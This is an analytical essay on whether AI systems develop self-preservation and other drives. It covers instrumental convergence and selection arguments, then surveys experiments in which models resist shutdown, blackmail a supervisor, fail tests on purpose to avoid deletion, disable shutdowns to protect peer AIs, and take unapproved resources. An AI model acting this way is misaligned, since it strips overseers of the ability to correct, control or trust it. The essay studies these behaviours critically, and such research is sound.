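The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a different account of drives in 2008. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises his argument that any system that pursues a goal efficiently will try to improve itself, keep its goal from changing, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody has to program these tendencies in, because being switched off, for example, would stop a system's progress towards almost any objective. Omohundro allowed an exception for systems explicitly built to behave otherwise.

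The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 into the thesis of instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his instrumental goals as self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligent AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would still have a reason to acquire more computers and to stop people from switching them off.

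Bostrom therefore agrees with Zador and LeCun that intelligence doesn't supply final goals. Zador and LeCun infer that an AI without a survival instinct won't fight to survive, but Bostrom thinks it will protect itself whenever it has to keep running to achieve its goals. The AI researcher Stuart Russell made the same point by saying, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into mathematics. A small example shows how their reasoning works. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of having the highest reward, and the agent should shut down only if that outcome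 is the one that shutting down leads to. So

P(staying on is best) = 3/4

If an agent can reach n outcomes by staying on, the probability that the best of them beats shutting down is n/(n + 1). With three such outcomes and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutting down is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of the three is worth 3/4. Turner and colleagues define power in much the same way, as how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals.

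The calculation includes no survival instinct or evolutionary history. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for many environments in which an agent can be destroyed or shut down, and they mention convergent evolution as a related case. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result to agents that don't choose perfectly.

The three-in-four result requires the agent to look ahead. An agent that cares only about the next moment compares one state reached by staying on with one reached by shutting down, and is equally likely to prefer either. Boudry's short-sighted goals would therefore remove this reason to stay on.

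The result also depends on how we count outcomes. If we treated the three outcomes of staying on as one, the agent would prefer to stay on only half the time. The same would happen if we split shutting down into three outcomes: shutting down today, tomorrow or the day after.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gets round the counting problem by comparing sets of options. An agent that stays on can usually still do nothing, which leads to roughly the same outcome as being off. If so, staying on gives it access to all four outcomes and can never be worse, however we count them. Suppose the agent tosses a coin when it has no preference. It will then stay on with probability

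3/4 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 7/8

The same reasoning applies to free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. It applies less well to money or computing power, because they don't help with every possible goal. Tarsney adds that the result may not predict much, because real choices usually open some options and close others, and we often can't tell which choice gives an agent more power unless we already know its goals. He thinks the result is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

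### Whether an AI's goals are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still finds that few of Bostrom's instrumental goals follow. In a one-off choice between any two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either.

A bias appears when choices come in sequence. In one of his examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day for many days, and taking one ends the game. Today's prize has an even chance of being better than any particular later prize, but it is unlikely to be better than all of them, so the agent will probably wait. The four-outcome example works the same way.

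Gallow calls this a bias towards having more choices later, and he shows that it can conflict with survival. Suppose an agent can either pick a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more later choices, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to pick safety. In the four-outcome example, the agent tends to stay on only because staying on leaves it more options.

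He also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to bring you milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by first amassing resources, since that would delay the milk.

Gallow finds the preservation of one's own desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this. It argues that an agent doesn't fail to do what its goal requires merely by changing that goal, so rationality alone doesn't require the agent to keep it.

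A more basic objection is that developers train an AI for particular tasks rather than drawing its goals at random. Gallow notes that the AI seems more likely to want to do those tasks than any of the countless other things it could want. Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that many different goals are consistent with the same training. The AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. Many of these functions differ only in situations the agent has never met, and in some of those situations avoiding shutdown would earn more reward under most of them.

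Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this assumption implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended pet albino snake, even if they have never come across one before. Thorstad argues that today's AI models also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to accept correction in many settings will probably also accept a request to shut down, even though its training may include few such requests.

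Thorstad also points out that an agent can have many goals at once. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds, but it drops them when he asks. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working but stop when asked, either because it cares what people want or because it takes the request as a sign that continuing would do harm.

These objections are strong against the calculation but weaker against Omohundro's original argument, which doesn't need random goals. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a goal that isn't random, and it still has to be running to achieve that goal. The same is true of most jobs people want AI to do. The argument only requires that the AI have a goal that shutdown would frustrate and that no other goal outweighs. Whether another goal outweighs it depends on how developers trained the AI, so the question can't be settled mathematically.

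In a Human Progress newsletter discussion, one writer imagined an intelligent drone instructed to find its target and blow itself up. The drone would have no instinct for self-preservation, because nobody had programmed one. Another writer replied that it would have to preserve itself until it reached the target. Both are right. The drone's self-preservation is instrumental, so unlike an instinct, it ends when it stops being useful. The octopus mother that starves while guarding her eggs is similar, except that natural selection set her goal and a hormone drives her behavior.

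Developers may be able to train this motive away. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad shows that if such an agent could extend its run from two steps to five, it would do so only about half the time, however much useful work it could do in the extra steps. Boudry's limited goals might have a similar drawback, since an agent that doesn't care about staying on has no reason to prevent an accidental shutdown.

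### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) accepts that natural selection produces selfish drives and argues that it also acts on AI. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems already vary in design and purpose. New models resemble old ones because developers copy parameters or reuse data and methods, so AI doesn't need to reproduce as animals do. Companies copy successful systems and abandon the rest.

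Hendrycks uses the rules that companies give AI agents to illustrate how this might go wrong. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies copy it. Agents that can deceive people, gain influence or persuade their owners not to switch them off would spread for similar reasons, without any person or AI intending it. Similarly, male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals without planning to spread their genes. The behavior evolved because the mother then mates again sooner. Hendrycks cites an estimate that these killings cause a quarter of cub deaths.

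He doubts that the processes that made some animals kind would protect us. Animals often help their relatives, but we are not related to AI systems. Animals also help those who help them in return, but advanced AI may eventually need nothing from us.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies tend to resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders control which dogs reproduce, and they have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Many breeds are now docile and obedient, the opposite of what Hendrycks expects selection to produce.

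We can see why the chooser matters from the Price equation, a general description of selection that Hendrycks cites because it doesn't mention genes. If z measures a trait and w is the number of copies that each individual leaves, and the copies keep the trait unchanged, the average of z changes in one generation by

Cov(w, z) / w̄

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and w̄ is the average number of copies. Suppose half of all AI agents resist correction. If companies make three copies of each resistant agent for every two copies of a compliant one, the resistant share rises to 60% after one generation and 98% after ten. If companies instead make one copy of each resistant agent for every two of a compliant one, the share falls to 33% and then to about 0.1%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they can't tell us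 which way selection will go.

Domesticated animals are good evidence that selection can change temperament in either direction. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs made some breeds more aggressive, and Boudry and Friederich warn that an army could do the same with AI. They define an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, so a domesticated animal isn't necessarily safe. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, since most of them choose their own mates.

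Breeding has not removed self-preservation even from the gentlest dogs, which still eat when hungry and run from danger. Breeders started with wolves, which already had these drives, and mainly changed how the animals behaved towards people. AI developers don't start with an animal that already has them, so dogs may be a poor guide to how much self-preservation to expect from AI. They are a better guide to whether people can select against aggression and dominance.

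Hendrycks expects competition to weaken developers' control over how AI evolves, because companies that test carefully may lose to those that don't. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators demanded safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed poor security, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The comparison holds only if customers can recognise an unsafe product. Plane crashes are obvious, but people whose AI agent deceives others on their behalf may think it is working very well.

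The best reply to the domestication argument is that breeders can't select against a trait they can't see. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, distinguish in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control AI reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers judge a complex AI by its behaviour and may never observe a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics.

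Unlike a dog being bred for tameness, an AI might work out what its developers want and pretend to comply. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose account has to start with AIs that aren't yet selfish. But instrumental convergence could give an AI a different motive to deceive. An AI that wanted to finish some task, and knew that developers would retrain it if they noticed, would have a reason to hide that goal even without any history of selection. Selection would then favour the AIs that hid their goals best.

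Both sides agree about the worst case, in which AI systems copy themselves, vary and compete without supervision. Boudry and Friederich would expect such systems to protect themselves and seek dominance, as animals do, and call this "going feral". Müller and colleagues think this may be close, since AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit prompting. But copying alone isn't enough, because the copies must also differ in ways they pass on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until someone defines it in measurable terms.

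### Natural selection and AI training compared

The disagreement is partly about which process people are comparing to natural selection. One is training, in which developers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The other is the later market competition, in which companies compete with their finished models. The two resemble natural selection in different ways.

| | Natural selection | Animal breeding | Training one model | Competition between models |
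|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of selection | Organisms and their genes | Animals with the traits a breeder wants | Changes to the model's parameters | Whole models and the methods behind them |
| Inheritance | Genes, with rare copying errors | Genes | Parameters from the previous step | Copied parameters, reused data, rivals' ideas |
| Chooser | None | The breeder | Developers, through the score they set | Companies, customers and regulators |
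| Reward for survival | Yes, if it helps reproduction | Only for animals the breeder wants to keep | Only if staying active improves the score | Yes, if users keep or copy the model |

Of the processes that shape AI systems, training is the least like natural selection. Animals that die young leave no offspring, so selection for survival affects almost every trait. When a model gives an unsuccessful answer, training adjusts the model slightly and continues. Boudry quotes Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive.

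But training can still reward self-protection on some tasks. In many video games a character that dies can't score any more points, and Turner and colleagues note that avoiding death helps an AI to finish a game and, if developers reward curiosity, to satisfy that too. Such a system learns to keep its character alive. Whether it would also learn to keep itself running depends on how broadly it generalises. Thorstad's point about albino snakes is less reassuring here, because if models carry lessons about theft into new situations, they may also carry over lessons about staying alive.

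Inheritance also works very differently in AI. When an animal or plant cell copies its DNA, it usually makes at most about one error per ten billion letters, and selection has to work with whatever variations appear. A computer can copy a model exactly, so most new variation comes from engineers' deliberate changes, which can be very large. Companies also borrow each other's ideas, which mixes the lineages together. Boudry and Friederich think these differences make AI development a marginal case of natural selection. Hendrycks replies in effect that selection needs only some resemblance from one version to the next, and that AI could go through many generations in the time one human generation takes.

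The most important difference between AI development and natural evolution is that, for now, people decide which models to train, release and copy. This makes AI development more like breeding than natural selection, and its results will depend on what developers reward and how much they can observe. That could change if AI systems take over designing their successors, although Boudry and Friederich point out that selection wouldn't be blind then either, because the AI would be planning its successors.

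### What each argument predicts

The arguments about AI make different predictions for each of the three groups of drives found in animals.

| Argument | Self-protection | Exploration and play | Dominance and care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives come from natural selection | Absent unless people build it in or let AI evolve | Only as much as training rewards | Absent by default |
| Drives are means to other goals | Present while the agent's goal requires it | Exploration when information is useful; no play for its own sake | Power over others when useful; no desire for rank itself, and care only as a means |
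| AI systems undergo blind selection | Present and increasing over generations | Present if it helps a system to spread | Dominance likely; care for humans unlikely |
| People breed AI systems | Weak if breeders notice and reject it | As much as customers want | Obedience and helpfulness, or aggression if the buyer wants it |

Exploration is the least useful evidence for choosing between the arguments, since all of them allow for it in some form. Self-protection is more informative, especially once an agent has finished its task. If the agent still resists shutdown at that point, something closer to an instinct seems more likely, whereas an agent that resists only while work remains is probably protecting itself as a means to an end. A desire for rank that brings no practical advantage would be even harder to explain as a means to another goal.

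Imitation makes any such test harder to interpret. A language model is trained on text about fear of death, playful children, ambitious rivals and devoted parents, so it could reproduce these behaviours without having evolved the drives behind them or needing those drives for a goal. To distinguish imitation from the other explanations, researchers have to change the agent's goal or the story around it and see whether the behaviour also changes.

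## What tests of AI systems show about self-preservation and other drives

AI systems are the only capable agents that natural selection did not produce, so their behaviour bears directly on whether drives come from intelligence or from evolution. The evidence is imperfect because today's language models learned from text written by people, whose drives did evolve. But researchers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, then change one sentence and repeat the test, which they cannot do with an animal.

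### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, ran the best-known shutdown test. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

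When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the resistance to conflicting orders. The user had asked for answers to all the problems, but the shutdown would come before the model could submit them. DeepMind's researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeating each version 1,000 times. They used a stricter standard than Palisade's, counting any response other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply.

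| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after they wipe it | 100% |
| To shut down after submitting its answers | 100% |

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. The threat of being wiped made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive. DeepMind's researchers don't claim that their wording would work in every setting, and Palisade's clarified wording didn't eliminate resistance even in DeepMind's version of the test.

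### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave models more ways to resist. In one scenario, Claude read in a fictional company's emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another scenario, the model's goal conflicted with the company's. Lawfare reports that all 16 models tested leaked confidential documents, at rates from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models. The leaks are weak evidence of a wish to survive, because a conflict over goals was enough to cause them.

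*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested for inconsistency instead of resistance. Each of 23 models judged 1,000 comparisons between an existing AI system and a slightly better replacement, once in the role of the existing system and once as the replacement. Thirteen models favoured whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of cases. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for GPT-5.2.

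This could be role-play, since a lawyer would also argue differently for each client. The researchers then let models judge under their own names, using real test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%. Either replacement would have ended its use, so this looks more like loyalty to a product family than self-preservation.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. The researchers counted arguing, stalling, misreporting and blocking the outcome as self-preservation, whatever the agent's reason. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, the rate of self-preservation was 26.4%, and in 70% of those cases the outcome the person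 needed never happened. Rates for individual models ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This definition is broad. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which many people would call caution. Zhang and colleagues also ran more useful comparisons, in which they kept the decision the same and changed who or what stood to lose.

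| Decision | Agent itself at risk | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling data to train a lie detector | 21% mislabelled lies when the detector would monitor the agent | 7% when it would monitor another agent or a person |
| Taking a knowledge test | 24% failed on purpose when a high score meant deletion | 5% when the score had no such consequence |
| Uninstalling itself and deleting its memory | 10% resisted | 54% when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of its notes |
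| Making a cost cut | 51% resisted when it would remove the agent | 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool |

The first two rows are the best evidence that some agents protected themselves in particular, though most did not. The last two rows show that agents also resisted to protect other people's data or a useful tool. Without these comparisons, researchers could mistake that resistance for self-preservation.

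### A simulated struggle for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put models in a situation more like an animal's. Agents moved around a 30-by-30 grid, spending 2 units of energy per step and gaining 50 from each piece of food. They died if they ran out. Agents could also share energy, spend 150 units on reproducing, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions listed these actions but set no goal.

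Agents reproduced and shared when food was plentiful. The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, since it faded once the situation was only a game. But running out of energy didn't switch off the model itself in either version. The added sentence may have changed the kind of story GPT-4o was continuing, and the instructions also asked agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings", which encourages them to play a character. The percentages are all multiples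 of one-sixth, so there were probably six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the sentence and one with it, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, even with the poison. The refusals may reflect a drive to survive, or a prediction that the agent would die before reaching the treasure.

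### Resources, cooperation and curiosity

In *SurvAIval*, agents resisted most often when the decision was to give up access or computing power (69% of runs), and all 15 models did so at least sometimes. Resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle. Keeping resources is different from seeking more. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) included tasks in which an agent could take more, for example by moving another team's budget without approval or using an account with a larger computing allowance. Across all seven tasks, some of which involved shutdown controls instead, ten models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

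Models also protect one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues gave models tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown. All the models they tested sometimes interfered, for instance by inflating the other AI's scores or disabling the shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it knew of another AI, compared with 1% when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused the task.

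*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with 50 runs per condition, confirmed that models did more to protect partners with whom they had worked well. When the partner was a human employee who might be fired, rather than an AI, the models protected the person about as often. This behavior is quite unlike the help between relatives that Hamilton's rule explains. It could come from training models to avoid harming others.

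*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) found that four models always chose deception over confession in a competitive game where they evaluated each other, although nobody had told them to deceive. The deception was a means to an end, as it was for the scrub jays.

There is much less evidence about curiosity. In the energy simulation, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly settled down once they had enough energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) measures curiosity by the questions models ask in conversation, but a model can ask good questions because users like them. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) compared models' questions with questions that people in various countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers, and found that the models' style was closest to that of Western countries.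 The models probably picked up this style from their training text, since an urge to learn would not need to have a Western style. A better test would give a model free time and novel but useless things to investigate, as researchers did with octopuses and bumblebees.

### Reasoning from means to ends

Instrumental convergence predicts that a model will resist shutdown while it has work to do and stop resisting once staying on no longer helps. DeepMind's last condition fits this prediction, since the models always complied after submitting their answers. *Instrumental Choices* tested the effect of usefulness more directly. When agents had permission to take a shortcut, they took it in about 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the task and in only about one if it didn't. When the researchers blocked the approved way of finishing, forbidden shortcuts rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37. Making the task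 sound critical or adding existential language had almost no effect.

The agents were clearly responding to what helped with their current task. People disagree about whether this is the general reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. In the discussion of DeepMind's post, one critic argued that a model might well see that continuing to run would help it, and obey only because it cares more about explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that a model trying to finish its current task would behave the same way, even if it had no general tendency to preserve itself.

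More thinking should strengthen the behaviour if means-to-ends reasoning is the main cause, but the results are mixed. Migliarini and colleagues found that the bias was 77% in a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that answers directly and 33% in one that reasons first. In the replication of the experiments on protecting other AIs, more reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Means-to-ends reasoning is therefore a good explanation for shortcuts and unfinished tasks, but a poor one for the models' bias towards the system they are playing.

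### Imitation of human writing

If models are imitating characters in their training text, their behaviour should change when researchers change the text or the character. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 had blackmailed people. They concluded that it fell back on how AIs behave in stories when it acted as an agent, because its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

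The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes the opposite kind of training, in which models learned from short answers that treated an AI's continued operation as valuable. The models then argued against shutdown in new conversations.

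These experiments show that text can create or weaken self-preservation, which is a good reason to take imitation seriously. Imitation would also explain why one sentence about a game affected GPT-4o so strongly. But the experiments don't show that stories caused the original behaviour, because good examples might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. Researchers could test this by training a model from scratch without any text about AIs or people trying to survive, but none of these studies did so.

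If imitation explains much of the self-preservation seen in language models, the behavior is more like an inherited trait than one that evolved separately, and it is weak evidence of what an intelligent agent without that inheritance would want.

### Too much reward for finishing

Developers reward models for completing tasks, which may teach them to keep going even when someone asks them to stop. This would explain why a model puts its maths problems ahead of a shutdown request. In DeepMind's test, whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. Palisade's researchers also think a drive to finish the task explains much of the resistance to shutdown.

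OpenAI raised a similar possibility in October 2026, when it disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring while following routine instructions. It suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

This account is hard to separate from means-to-ends reasoning, because both predict resistance while work remains. If reward for finishing causes the resistance, then resistance should grow during reinforcement learning and shrink if developers also reward stopping on request. The ideal experiment would train two copies of a model that differ only in this reward, but none of these studies includes it.

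Indirect evidence counts against reward for finishing tasks as the explanation, at least for blackmail and for protecting other AIs. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude's behaviour on their tests improved during reinforcement learning. In the replication study, OLMo, a small open model, misbehaved at about the same overall rate at three stages of training after it had learned to use tools. Neither result is much evidence about shutdown during a maths task, where reward for finishing is the most plausible explanation.

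### Artefacts of the test

A behaviour that exists only because of the test's design should disappear in ordinary settings or after small changes in wording. Elstner and colleagues built four realistic settings in which an agent could scheme to protect itself or gain resources. The models they tested almost never did so, and the highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. The researchers could induce high rates of scheming by adding instructions designed to encourage independence and determination, but text from real products rarely had this effect.

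*Survive at All Costs* (2026) put models under threat of shutdown in 1,000 test cases and found that risky behaviour was common. Because the test was built around that threat, the high rate is weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in normal use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, and criticises the AI research for lacking a strong theoretical framework.

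Models may also realise that they are in a test. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test. We would expect the opposite if it resisted only because it thought the situation was fictional. Telling agents in *SurvAIval* that they were being evaluated reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Awareness of a test may therefore hide some misbehaviour. Test design explains many of the highest rates, but it can't easily explain why deletion made agents fail a knowledge test almost five times as often.

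### Whether these are drives

A drive has to last across many situations, and the evidence for that is uneven.

| Drive | Seen in AI systems? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Yes | Mostly with unfinished work, a threat of deletion or unclear priorities |
| Exploration | Some | One simulation; otherwise mainly questions in conversation |
| Play | No good evidence | These studies did not test for play |
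| Dominance | No good evidence | Some agents killed for energy, but none of these studies tested for a desire for rank |
| Care for others | Yes | Stronger for trusted partners, and similar for AIs and people |
| Deception | Yes | Usually to protect something or win a game |

Self-protective behavior in AI systems is often unstable. With one instruction, GPT-5 went from resisting shutdown most of the time to never resisting. By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail test, according to The Next Web (2026), but Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. In situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models.

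Individual models are somewhat consistent, as individual birds were in the tests of fear. Models that showed more self-preservation in one part of *SurvAIval* tended to show more in the other (a rank correlation of 0.74). Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closest to having a stable tendency. It had the highest rate in *SurvAIval* and the second highest in *Instrumental Choices*, whose tasks are quite different.

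Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour in *SurvAIval* barely changed when the researchers threatened it with restriction instead of deletion. An animal protecting its life should care about that difference, so the model may be resisting for some reason other than survival. Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked restriction in 39 percentage points fewer runs than deletion. These tendencies can also differ greatly between models from one company. Gemini 4 Argon blocked the threatened outcome least often of the models tested, so a model can be highly capable without a strong tendency to protect itself.
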